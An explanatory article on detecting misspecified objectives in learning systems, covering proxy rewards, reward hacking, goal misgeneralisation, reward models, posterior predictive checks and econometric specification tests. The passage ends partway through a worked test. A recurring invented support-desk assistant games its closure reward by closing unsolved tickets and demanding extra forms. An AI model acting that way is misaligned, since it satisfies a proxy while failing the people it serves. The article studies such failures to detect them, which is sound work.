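# Detecting misspecified task objectives in deployed learning systems

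## What it means for a task objective to be misspecified

Training adjusts a machine-learning system to raise a number, such as its accuracy on labelled examples, its points in a game or a score from human raters. People choose that number as a stand-in for something a computer cannot measure directly, such as a correct diagnosis or a satisfied customer. The objective is misspecified when optimising it leads away from what those people want. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "specification" for the task of conveying to a system what its designers want it to do. It compares the difficulty to that of delegating work to another person, whose understanding or incentives may differ from those of the person who assigned it.

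### Goal, proxy and framing

The *intended goal* is what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that the system optimises in its place. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says developers build such proxies from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that verify an answer. It considers a proxy misspecified when it doesn't rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A written instruction can also serve as a proxy, just as a reward can. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a lossy projection of what the user has in mind, so an agent can satisfy the prompt literally and still violate the intent.

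Before choosing a proxy, someone decides what the system will predict or earn reward for, for whom, over what period and with which options. These choices make up the *task framing*. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed a corporate data science team that wanted better "leads", meaning prospective customers. The goal stayed recognisably the same throughout the project, but its descriptions, target variables and proxies changed. Passi and Barocas conclude that lead quality was never an existing variable that the team only had to measure. Data availability drives many of these changes. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes data scientists who switch to another outcome variable when the data for their first choice do not exist.

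A wrong framing is rarely obvious to whoever is working within it. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, uses the term "unflagged misframing" for cases where an agent settles on an unintended framing without asking and then produces coherent work. The model trains and the evaluation runs, but the result answers a different question from the one intended.

### A support desk

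In an invented example, a support desk runs an assistant that earns a reward for each ticket it closes within a day. It closes 920 of 1,000 tickets in time, but in 300 of those cases the customer's problem remains. It scores 92% on the proxy objective. The intended goal is to solve customers' problems, and the assistant does this for 620 of the 1,000 tickets, or 62%, counting the 80 open tickets as unsolved.

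The 30-point gap does not by itself prove that the objective is misspecified. If every possible version of the assistant scored 30 points too high, the proxy would still rank the versions correctly and training on it would do no harm. Training does harm when the proxy and the intended goal rank versions differently. Suppose a slower version would close only 800 of 1,000 tickets but solve the problems behind 720 of them. It would score lower than the first version on the proxy (80% against 92%) but higher on the intended goal (72% against 62%), so training on the proxy would push towards the worse assistant.

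In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions "hackable" when one ranks policy A above policy B and the other ranks B above A, where a policy is a rule for acting. They prove that, if policies may act at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. As they acknowledge, the definition is conservative because it requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would find that change.

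Rewarding a help desk system for closing tickets is a framing error, because a ticket can be closed without solving the problem. Reweighting the reward cannot fix this, because no term in it measures whether the problem was solved.

The objective function, the formula that turns events into a score, also contains an error. It adds a point when the assistant closes a ticket but subtracts nothing when the customer reopens it the next morning. Even a manager who accepts closure as the event to score would want the ticket to stay closed.

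The remaining error can arise if the desk replaces its hand-written formula with a reward learned from its staff, who compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. A *hypothesis space* is the set of models or objectives that a system can represent and choose among. Here it contains every weighting of speed, politeness and closure, but no term for the effort a reply requires from the customer. Some staff will prefer a reply because it spares the customer from filling in the same form a third time, and no weighting in the space can represent that reason.

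Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources, several attributes that people value, and a proxy that includes only some of them. They prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could still raise the proxy by giving up a little of an omitted attribute in exchange for more of an included one. At the support desk, the customer's time is an omitted attribute, so the assistant will ask for one more form whenever that produces a few more closures. Whether people end up worse off overall depends on further conditions, and some omissions are harmless. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A reward for two of the rooms never ranks a worse plan above a better one, but a reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks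 a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

### A line fitted to a curve

Statisticians use "misspecified" to describe models. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt calls a model well-specified if some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution of the data, and misspecified otherwise. The missing effort term at the support desk is an example of misspecification. Well-specification is an ideal, and *Models as Approximations II* (2016) holds that in practice there are only degrees of misspecification.

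The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a small example of misspecification. The data follow y = x² plus random noise with variance 1, but the analyst fits a straight line by least squares, whose slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. If x is spread evenly over −1 to 1, the left and right halves of the curve cancel, so the slope is 0 and the best line is flat at 1/3, the average of x². If x is spread evenly over 0 to 1, the covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12 and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1.

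| Range of x | Best line | Average squared gap between line and curve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 1/3 | 4/45, about 0.089 |
| 0 to 1 | −1/6 + x | 1/180, about 0.006 |
| −1 to 0 | −1/6 − x | 1/180, about 0.006 |

More data does not help, because as the sample grows, the fitted line converges on the best line for that range, which is still wrong. The flat line, for example, predicts 1/3 at x = 1, where the curve's value is 1. The three ranges also give three different lines for the same curve. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove in general that the best line depends on where the data lie if and only if the true relation is nonlinear.

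The last column of the table shows that the average squared gap on either half of the range is a sixteenth of what it is on the whole range, so detecting it amid noise with variance 1 would take a large sample. Buja and colleagues point out that a wrong model is more likely to look well-specified over a narrow range, and they warn that satisfactory diagnostics may still hide misspecification. The error becomes obvious only outside the fitted range. At x = −1, the line fitted to the data from 0 to 1 predicts −7/6, but the curve is at 1.

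One commenter on Steinhardt's essay objects that a capable learner would try shapes other than a straight line and soon find the parabola. That seems right for a curve whose bend shows in the data, but Steinhardt is concerned with quantities that nobody observes, such as a person's values. He imagines a model that infers consumers' preferences from the drinks they buy, without information about the weather. The model may attribute the taste for cold drinks to some recorded variable that happens to track temperature, or it may move the drinks' utilities closer together and treat the remaining variation as noise. It can then predict purchases well and still be wrong about preferences. The support desk's learned reward runs the same risk. If low-effort replies also tend to be short, the model may infer that the staff like brevity.

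### Failures that resemble misspecification

Overfitting happens when a model is too flexible for the amount of data, so its estimate depends too much on noise. More data fixes this. The line fitted to the parabola has the opposite problem, since it is too inflexible despite plenty of data.

A shift in the data means the inputs after deployment differ from those in training, as when a new product brings the desk new kinds of ticket. A change in the distribution of x alone changes the best coefficients of a misspecified linear model, but not those of a linear model that correctly gives the average of y at each x. Shift and misspecification therefore often appear together, and an alarm meant to detect one may be caused by the other. Misspecification can also cause harm without any shift, since a proxy can be wrong from the first day, as the desk's was.

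Goal misgeneralisation is hard to distinguish from misspecification because both can produce a competent system that pursues something nobody wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a failure in which the system learns a wrong goal even though the specification is correct. In the paper's main example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training it shares the world with an expert bot that knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated negative reward, even though the reward function was correct and the agent could observe its past reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of capability,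 and it was less harmful because standing still incurs almost no negative reward.

The remedy differs too. Shah and colleagues trained another agent on short episodes in which monsters were almost always present, and it kept collecting protective shields long after the monsters were gone. Longer training episodes, with monster-free stretches, fixed this without any change to the reward. They would not have fixed a misspecified reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both faults can occur in one system. Greater competence does not fix either one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that if a planner scores its plans by a biased reward, a better model of the world may only make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the support desk assistant's reward is corrected to count only solved problems, but its training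 tickets all concern lost passwords. The assistant could learn to send a reset link whatever the question, and an audit of the reward would find nothing wrong.

### Objectives learned from people

Many current systems are trained with a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behaviour, instead of a hand-written objective. Developers usually show people pairs of outputs, ask them to pick one from each pair, and adjust the function until the preferred outputs tend to score higher. They then train the main system to maximise the score. The score is therefore a proxy objective estimated from human judgements. It can be wrong because the raters rewarded the wrong thing, or because the function cannot represent what they cared about. Getting a high score in ways that fail the intended goal is called *reward hacking*, and it has its own detection methods.

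*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from observed behaviour, such as the transcripts of the desk's best human agents, by looking for one under which that behaviour makes sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat a demonstration as a choice from all the courses of action the person could have taken. They interpret other signals the same way, so someone who switches a robot off has chosen stopping over whatever the robot was about to do. The system has to assume what the alternatives were, which is the weak point of this approach. A human agent who never offers refunds may dislike them or may lack the authority to give them, and the inferred reward depends on which explanation the system assumes.

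To get from choices to values, both methods need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the *noisily rational model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in value:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

Dividing this expression by its sum over all the options gives the probability that the person picks a given option. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. If one of two replies is better by one unit of value, the model predicts that the person picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that reward models are usually fitted to pairwise comparisons with β = 1. The system then uses Bayes' rule to reweight each candidate reward in proportion to how probable that reward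 made the observed choice.

The value of β is itself an assumption that can be wrong. Standard methods use the same β for all feedback, but *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it where the feedback is less reliable. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), setting β too high is especially harmful to the inferred reward, because the system then treats people's mistakes as preferences. The formula is also only one way to model noisy choice, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for considering others. Doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, a mild ambiguity that no number of choices can resolve. A low estimate of β may mean that the person was careless, or that they cared about something the hypothesis space doesn't include.

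The system could find some of the support desk's errors by itself, but not all of them. The reopened tickets are already in its database, so a recount would expose them. Staff choices that no weighting predicts are partly visible in the fit, unless the system treats them as carelessness. But if a customer gave up without reopening the ticket, the log entry looks the same as one for a solved problem, so somebody has to ask the customer. An *internal check* uses the system's model, its training data and the signals it already receives. *Outside data* are measurements or judgements whose errors do not come from the objective or data under test. For any detection method, we should therefore ask what information it needs and whether the system can produce that information itself.

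## Predictive checks on a model that may be wrong

A system that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each hypothesis the system considers. It multiplies each probability by how probable that hypothesis makes the observed data, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior*. Because the posterior probabilities add up to 1 however bad the hypotheses are, they can rank the hypotheses but cannot show that all of them are wrong. A *predictive check* can show this without outside data, because it compares the observed data with data simulated from the model.

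### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a system considers two hypotheses about a coin, 60% heads and 50% heads, and gives each a prior probability of one half. It then records 90 heads in 100 flips. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The posterior odds are therefore 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1.4 million to 1.

The 60% hypothesis fits the data poorly despite those odds. A coin with a 60% chance of heads gives 60 heads on average in 100 flips, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9, so 90 heads is 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. The odds favor this hypothesis only because the fair coin fits even less well, with 90 heads 8 standard deviations above its mean.

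More flips would strengthen the wrong conclusion. The general result uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written d(θ) for a hypothesis θ. To compute it, take the logarithm of the true probability of an observation divided by its probability under θ, and average this over data from the true source. The divergence is zero if θ matches the truth and positive otherwise. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain that after n observations, up to rescaling,

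posterior(θ) ≈ prior(θ) × exp(−n × (d(θ) − d*)),

where d* is the smallest divergence in the hypothesis space. The posterior thus settles on the member closest to the truth, however far away that member is. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, d is 0.226 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.368 for the 50% hypothesis. The difference of 0.142 per flip accounts for the 1.4 million to 1 after 100 flips. After 1,000 flips with the same share of heads, the odds would exceed 10⁶¹ to 1.

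Gelman and Shalizi warn that the hypothesis that is "closest" in this narrow sense may give poor values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions. If two hypotheses are equally close, the posterior may never settle on one. For example, if a coin is fair and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, the posterior odds wander between them forever. The theorems that guarantee that Bayesian learning finds the truth do not rule out these failures, because they hold with probability 1 according to the prior, and a prior that leaves out the truth gives probability zero to the data on which learning fails.

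One could add a third hypothesis, "none of the above", but applying Bayes' rule would require someone to specify how probable it makes the data, and the result depends on that choice. If it makes every sequence of flips equally probable, it is the same as the fair-coin hypothesis, and the data are 1.4 million times more probable under the 60% hypothesis. If it instead makes every heads rate from 0 to 100% equally probable, the data are about 500 million times more probable under it than under the 60% hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi make the same point more generally, that a catch-all hypothesis can change the posterior substantially.

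### How a predictive check works

A predictive check doesn't require an alternative hypothesis. *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) credits Box (1980) with the *prior predictive check*. For the coin, it works as follows.

1. Choose a test statistic T, a number computed from a whole data set, such as the count of heads.
2. Draw a heads rate at random from the prior.
3. Simulate 100 flips with that rate and compute T for them.
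4. Repeat the last two steps many times, and record how often the simulated T is at least as large as the observed one.

The *posterior predictive check*, which goes back to Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984, changes only the second step. It draws the heads rate from the posterior, so the simulated data come from the model as fitted. The result is

p = Pr(T(simulated) ≥ T(observed) | data).

A p close to 0 means the fitted model almost never produces a value as large as the observed one. A p close to 1 is a warning too, since the model almost always produces a larger one.

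If the model contains only the 60% and 50% hypotheses, the posterior predictive probability of 90 or more heads is about 2 in 100 billion. A thousand simulated data sets would almost certainly contain no such case. The model therefore fails the check, even though nobody has suggested that the rate might be 90%. It also fails the prior predictive check, where the probability is about 1 in 100 billion.

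The two checks can give different results when the prior is wide. Suppose the model allows any heads rate and treats all rates as equally probable. Every count from 0 to 100 then has the same prior predictive probability, 1/101, so 90 or more heads has p = 11/101, or 0.11. Even 100 heads in 100 flips would give p = 1/101, or about 0.01. A prior predictive check tests whether the data were surprising given everything assumed beforehand, and few counts would be surprising under such a vague prior. The posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced data like these. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), who developed the posterior version further, argue that a Bayesian analysis should include at least one such check, because the analysis depends on the whole model and can badly mislead when the model is implausible.

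Analysts often use plots instead of a single p-value. Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of how income affects voting in the United States. The first model gave each state its own baseline but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Plots of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. The researchers then let the effect vary by state, without ever computing the probability that either model was true. They found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

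Another of their examples concerns the redrawing of electoral districts. The standard model assumed that redrawing shifted partisan bias by a constant amount. A plot showed that past bias predicted later bias much more strongly in places that had kept their districts, and a revised model showed that redrawing mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favored. Because the plot showed the direction of the error as well as its existence, it helped the researchers see what to change much more than a p-value alone would have.

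### Using the same data twice

A check is *calibrated* if, when the model is right, p falls below 0.05 in 5% of data sets, below 0.5 in half of them, and so on. Posterior predictive checks are generally not calibrated, because they compare the model with the same data it was fitted to, which makes the check too easy to pass.

In an extreme case, the check cannot fail. Suppose a model estimates the average of some measurements, with known noise and a flat prior. If the test statistic is also the average, the simulated averages centre exactly on the observed one, and the p-value is one half for every possible data set. The problem is smaller for statistics that the fit tracks less closely.

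Held-out checks fix this by fitting the model to one part of the data and checking it on another. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, note that such checks are calibrated under standard conditions. In the coin example, suppose the ten tails came in one block, from flip 71 to flip 80, and the model allows any heads rate. Fitted to all 100 flips, the model predicts about 89 heads, so the observed 90 gives a p-value of about one half. Fitted to only the first 50 flips, which were all heads, it predicts about 49 heads in the last 50. There were 40, and under the model the chance of so few is about 1 in 1,900.

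This works because the split follows the order of the flips. If the flips had been split into two groups at random, each group would have had about five tails and the head count would usually have passed. Splitting also leaves less data for fitting. Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, point out that a suitable held-out set is hard to construct when observations depend strongly on each other. An alternative is to keep all the data and calibrate p by simulation, but refitting the model to many synthetic data sets can take too much computation.

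Statisticians disagree about how much calibration matters. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman distinguishes model checking from hypothesis testing because a check does not aim to reject a model that everyone already believes is wrong. This is a reasonable defence of uncalibrated checks when an analyst looks at a plot and decides what to improve. It is weaker for a deployed system that raises an alarm whenever p falls below a threshold, because without calibration nobody knows how often the alarm should sound by chance.

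### The test statistic decides what a check can find

The model with a fitted heads rate also assumes that the flips are independent. The head count cannot test this, since it ignores order. A better statistic is the number of switches, or places where a head follows a tail or the reverse. The observed sequence has all ten tails in one block with heads on both sides, so it has two switches. If the same 90 heads and 10 tails came in random order, we would expect 2 × 90 × 10/100 = 18 switches, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. The observed number is about 9 standard deviations below that.

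That figure compares the sequence with shuffled versions of itself, all of which contain exactly ten tails. An ordinary posterior predictive check also lets the number of tails vary. Some simulated sequences then have few switches because they contain few tails, which widens the spread. With a uniform prior on the heads rate, the gap shrinks to about 2.4 standard deviations and p is about 0.003, so the model still fails. Holding the number of tails fixed removes variation unrelated to order.

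A model can also be bad even when its averages match the data. Gelman and Shalizi describe certain models fitted to social networks that produced a mixture of two kinds of network, both very different from the real one. The averages of the fitted statistics still matched the observed values, so the failure became clear only when researchers simulated whole networks.

Passing a check is therefore weak evidence for a model unless the check could have failed. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if it has a high probability of detecting an error when one is present. The head count is not a severe test of whether coin flips are independent, no matter how many flips it includes. Gelman and Shalizi recommend identifying the errors that would undermine a particular conclusion, then choosing a statistic sensitive to them. Economists widely use specification tests, which check whether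 two estimates of the same quantity disagree.

The support desk's learned reward, which has no term for the customer's effort, needs a statistic of this kind. Suppose staff compared 200 pairs of replies that were equal in speed, politeness and closure, but one reply in each pair required an extra form. The model must predict an even split, whatever its weights and its value of β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the better option. The predicted number of choices for the reply without the form is therefore 100, with a standard deviation of about 7. If staff choose it 160 times, the result is about 8.5 standard deviations from the prediction.

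Carelessness cannot explain this result, because careless choices would also split evenly. The model might still predict a normal share of staff choices correctly overall, since such pairs are rare. Robots that learn from people's corrections can use a related measure, their confidence that at least one objective they can represent explains the correction. At the support desk, though, somebody has to think of counting forms, and the log has to include them.

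### Recent checks on generative models and inverse problems

Many generative models produce each output from a few hidden numbers, called latent variables. Developers train the model as though these numbers followed a simple distribution, called the prior, which is often a bell curve. After training, the numbers the model infers from real data may follow a different distribution, in which case drawing from the prior gives unrealistic outputs. A common remedy is to estimate the distribution of the inferred numbers, known as the *aggregated posterior*, and draw from that.

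Dutta and Moran propose a check of this two-stage procedure that splits the data into three parts. One part trains the model, another supplies the distribution of hidden variables, and the last provides the observations for the comparison. In a simulation, they fitted a model with two hidden variables to ten measured ones. The model assumed that the hidden variables followed one bell curve centred at zero, but their true values came from two clusters, centred at (3, 3) and (−1, −1). Over 500 simulated data sets, samples from the assumed prior almost always failed the check. Samples from the aggregated posterior gave p-values close to uniform, as a calibrated check should when the simulated data are realistic.

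The test statistic was the average over all the variables. The clusters have weights of 70% and 30%, so their overall centre is (1.8, 1.8), and samples from the assumed prior fall in the wrong place. But a single broad cloud with the correct centre and spread would also have passed, so this statistic does not show that the procedure reproduces the clusters. The experiment does show that a false assumption inside a model does not necessarily make its outputs wrong, and that a predictive check tests only the outputs.

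The results were less clear-cut for variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress data into latent variables and reconstruct the data from them. On simulated data with frequent extreme values, the p-values from 200 trials clustered near 0 and 1. Dutta and Moran cannot tell whether the sampling procedure caused this or whether ordinary training and approximation errors were still too large. On stock-index returns and images of handwritten digits, the version that reused encoded real observations gave p-values consistent with uniformity. Dutta and Moran's theory also requires the checking set to be small relative to the other two sets, because enough checking data makes even a tiny estimation error detectable.

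Liu and colleagues take a different approach, which needs neither held-out data nor a hand-picked alternative model. They fit the same model twice, each time looking for a distribution Q over its parameters. Both fits include the same penalty for moving away from the prior, but they score the data differently:

- The standard posterior maximises the sum of the average log-probabilities, Σ average[log p(yᵢ | θ)].
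- The "predictively oriented" posterior maximises the sum of the logs of the average probabilities, Σ log average[p(yᵢ | θ)].

Both scores average over Q. The second score rewards a mixture of parameter values if the mixture predicts better than any single value. If the model is right, the two fits' predictions should converge as data accumulate. If it is wrong, the standard posterior still narrows to one least-bad value, while the other fit can stay spread out. A lasting difference between their predictions is therefore evidence of misspecification.

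To turn this into a test, Liu and colleagues measure the difference between the two sets of predictions, then repeat the procedure on data sets simulated from the fitted model to see how large a difference to expect when the model is right. On small regression problems, the test detected wrong curves. Detection was easier with larger samples and harder with more parameters. Their proof that the test has the correct false-alarm rate covers only models that are linear in their parameters and depends on further conditions they have not established.

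They also tried the method on simulated seismic data, inferring underground wave speeds from the travel times between 16 sensors. The model had 441 unknown speeds and 256 readings, and one version assumed the wrong sensor positions. The formal test would have required too much computation, so they compared maps of the two posteriors by eye. The maps were almost identical when the assumed positions were correct and clearly different when they were wrong. This is encouraging, but it is only one synthetic example, and the sensor positions could not be identified as the cause from the difference between the maps.

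The method also works only if a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any single one. It would not detect the error in the coin example, because a mixture of a 60% coin and a 50% coin can never give more than 60% heads. Both fits would therefore settle on the 60% hypothesis and agree with each other. Simply counting the heads would reveal the error.

### Bad models and bad inference

*Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies misspecification in probabilistic programs, which define a statistical model and fit it to data. Language models increasingly write these programs. A program can run without errors and still use the wrong distribution, for example one that rules out the extreme values in the data. The researchers built 20 pairs of correct and faulty programs and ran each pair on ten data sets, for 200 cases covering 14 types of error. Every faulty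 program ran and returned numbers of the right form, so ordinary software tests found none of the errors.

| Method | Errors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| The three statistical methods above combined | 62% | 2% |
| The combination plus a search over standard models | 78% | 2% |
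| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and comparison with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The 88% is an upper bound because it depends on having the correct program, and anyone who has that has little need of a detector. The realistic range is 62% to 78%. The missed errors again reflect the choice of statistic. The checks used features such as the mean, spread, maximum and number of zeros. One error in how a program converted its inputs into probabilities often left those features intact, and the full method detected it only 26% of the time. Some programs that ignored differences between groups also went undetected because their predictions were wide enough to cover the data.

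These errors also occurred in programs that the researchers had not deliberately broken. Xu and colleagues asked nine language models to write programs from neutral descriptions. Between 15% and 47% of the programs that ran were misspecified, depending on the language model. In a repair experiment with 98 of these programs, feedback from the statistical checks led to a correct version in 84% of cases, compared with 46% with no feedback and 36% when the feedback reported that all software tests had passed. Reporting a pass on irrelevant tests can evidently do harm by discouraging further changes to a faulty program.

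A check can fail because of the model or the fitting procedure, since it tests both together. Most of these programs fit their models with a *sampler*, an algorithm that draws parameter values from the posterior. If the sampler gets stuck, its draws do not represent the posterior, and even a correct model can fail the check. Some of the faulty programs had this problem because their models, though reasonable, were written in a form that the sampler could not explore. Xu and colleagues left out mixture models and small Bayesian neural networks because the sampler failed even on the correct versions. They therefore treat their false-alarm rate of 2% as a lower bound.

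Simulation-based calibration helps to distinguish a wrong model from a faulty fitting procedure when a predictive check fails. It draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and tests whether the fitting procedure recovers the parameters as often as it should. Because it never uses the real data, it is almost useless for detecting a wrong model on its own, with a detection rate of 5%. But if the procedure works on the simulated data and the predictive check on the real data still fails, the model is the more likely cause. This is not conclusive, because the procedure may still work badly on data like the real data. The method also requires many refits, which makes it impractical for large models.

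Even with a sound sampler, the cause of a failure can remain unclear. Xu and colleagues used simple rules to guess the type of error from the failed diagnostics, and the first guess was right for 61% of the detected errors. Several different errors made the predictions too narrow, so the rules often failed to distinguish them. At the support desk, a badly fitted reward might likewise result from a missing term, inconsistent staff or an optimiser that stopped too early.

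### Whether doubt belongs in the prior

Predictive checks are hard to reconcile with one view of Bayesian statistics, in which the posterior contains everything that can be learned from the data. On this view, anyone who doubts a model should add the alternatives to the hypothesis space and update. Schervish's 1995 textbook, which Gelman and Shalizi quote, argues that people should include every distribution they would consider, and that once they have, they cannot reject the whole set without giving up on probability models altogether. Lecture slides from CBMS-MUM (2012) similarly call model comparison the Bayesian way to handle uncertainty about a model and treat checking as an exploratory tool for deciding whether to look for alternatives.

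This position has two advantages. Comparing models shows the analyst which one to use next, whereas a failed check may leave them without a replacement. And a small p-value can make the evidence against a model look much stronger than it is when the available alternatives explain the data no better. Gelman and Shalizi accept this second point and do not propose replacing posterior probabilities with p-values.

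Their main objection is that nobody can list all the models that might be true. They write that they have never seen a social science model that came close to including every systematic influence. They add that scientists can recognise a failing theory before they have a better one. Physicists knew that Newtonian physics was failing, partly because of anomalies in Mercury's orbit, before relativity and quantum mechanics replaced it. A method that only compares the models on a list cannot represent such knowledge.

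They also object that the posterior probability of a model can depend heavily on details that barely affect its conclusions. Suppose a model contains an unknown average, with a prior spread evenly over a range much wider than the data. Making the range 100 times wider hardly changes the estimate of the average, but it divides the model's odds against any rival by 100. Very flexible models also need checks, because they still make assumptions. The coin model that allows every possible heads rate still assumes independent flips, and the block of tails shows that assumption is wrong.

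Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as another testable assumption and check the model outside Bayesian updating. When a check fails, they prefer to build a larger model that contains the old one as a special case.

Their paper appeared in 2013 with several replies. The psychologist Kruschke agreed that the posterior identifies only which parameter values are "less bad", and that checks let an analyst move beyond the initial set of models. But he argued that the check can and should be Bayesian, with the analyst estimating an expanded model once a discrepancy appears. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, accepted the criticism of the usual view but disagreed about Bayesian confirmation theory, which measures support for a hypothesis by changes in its probability. Mayo (2016), in *Gelman at the PSA*, welcomed the position as "a kind of error statistical Bayesianism".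 According to a contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that the philosophy is underdeveloped.

The two sides differ less in practice than in philosophy, since both end up fitting a better model. The benchmark of faulty programs partly supports both. Predictive checks found more than half of the errors without any alternative model, and a search over a small library of standard models found errors that the checks had missed. That search succeeded only because the library contained a better model than the faulty program. A deployed system can run such a search automatically, but only over the models that its designers supplied. It needs a separate check for errors that those models can't reveal, and the designers will usually have chosen the test statistics for that check too.

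### What a pass means for an objective

Suppose the support desk builds a model to predict which tickets will close within a day. The model predicts the right number of closures for each product, weekday and type of question, including in held-out weeks, so it has passed severe tests as a model of closures. But nearly a third of the tickets that the assistant closed left the customer's problem unsolved. The predictive checks can't detect this because they compare recorded closures with simulated closures and use no data on whether problems were solved.

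More elaborate checks on the same records would not fix this. Xu and colleagues note that no predictive check can distinguish two programs that make the same predictions but have different causal structures. Gelman and Shalizi warn that passing every check does not make a model safe, because modern models contain many quantities that nobody observes. A person's reasons for preferring one reply to another are unobserved in the same way.

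A pass is still useful for a learned reward. If the model reproduces staff choices on held-out pairs, including pairs selected to expose a missing term, the hypothesis space is probably rich enough to describe how the staff chose. However, a pass does not show that the staff chose well. Suppose their manager had told them to prefer whichever reply would close the ticket sooner. A reward model that reproduced all their choices would pass, and training on it would still push the assistant towards closing tickets without solving the customers' problems.

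## Tests that compare two estimates of the same quantity

Predictive checks require the user to choose a test statistic, whereas econometricians often derive one from the model. If a model is right, two ways of calculating the same number must agree apart from sampling error, so a large gap between them is evidence against the model. *Specification tests* of this kind are internal checks and, like predictive checks, need no rival model.

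The RESET test, which James Ramsey published in 1969, checks the shape of a regression. The analyst fits a line, squares its predictions, adds the squares as an extra input and fits again. If the original shape was right, the true coefficient on the squares is zero. For the line fitted to y = x² between 0 and 1, the squared prediction is (x − 1/6)², which contains the missing x² term, so with enough data the test will detect the error. The test is much less useful for detecting a missing variable. If that variable's average changes linearly with the included variables, the fitted slopes absorb its effect and the test detects no curvature.

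Halbert White's 1982 information matrix test compares two estimates of how much the data reveal about a parameter. Both come from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. One is the curvature of this function at its peak, and the other is the variance of its slope from one observation to the next. In a correct model they are equal. Suppose a model of ticket-handling times assumes a variance of 1 around an unknown mean. The curvature is then 1 per observation whatever the data, but the variance of the slope equals the real variance of the handling times. If the real variance is 4, the model is wrong, and its standard error for the mean is half what it should be. The test tends to perform poorly in small samples.

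### The cost of a minute's delay

Suppose the support desk wants to estimate the cost to customers, in dollars, of a minute's delay, and has two independent sets of choices. In the first, customers decide whether to pay for a faster queue, and a preference model gives an estimate of 0.50 per minute, with a standard error of 0.05. In the second, customers decide whether to accept a credit for waiting longer, and the same model gives an estimate of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.06. The difference is 0.30, with a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.06²) = 0.078, so the estimates are 3.8 standard errors apart. If the model were correct, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 8,000 samples, so the desk should reject the model.

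The desk can't tell from the rejection what is wrong. Customers may demand more money to give up time than they would pay to save it, or the two sets may come from different kinds of customer. Either way, a single fixed cost per minute cannot describe both sets.

This test is possible because the cost is *over-identified*, meaning that the data give two constraints on one unknown. With only the paid-queue choices, the desk would get 0.50 and have nothing to compare it with. Denis Sargan introduced the general test of over-identifying restrictions in 1958, and Lars Peter Hansen extended it in 1982. The general test handles any number of constraints, and for this example it has three steps.

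1. Pool the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The result is 0.623.
2. Divide each estimate's distance from the pooled value by its standard error, then square and add the results. The total is 14.8, which is the square of the 3.8 standard errors above.
3. Compare the total with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of spare constraints. Here there is one, and a correct model would exceed 6.6 only 1% of the time.

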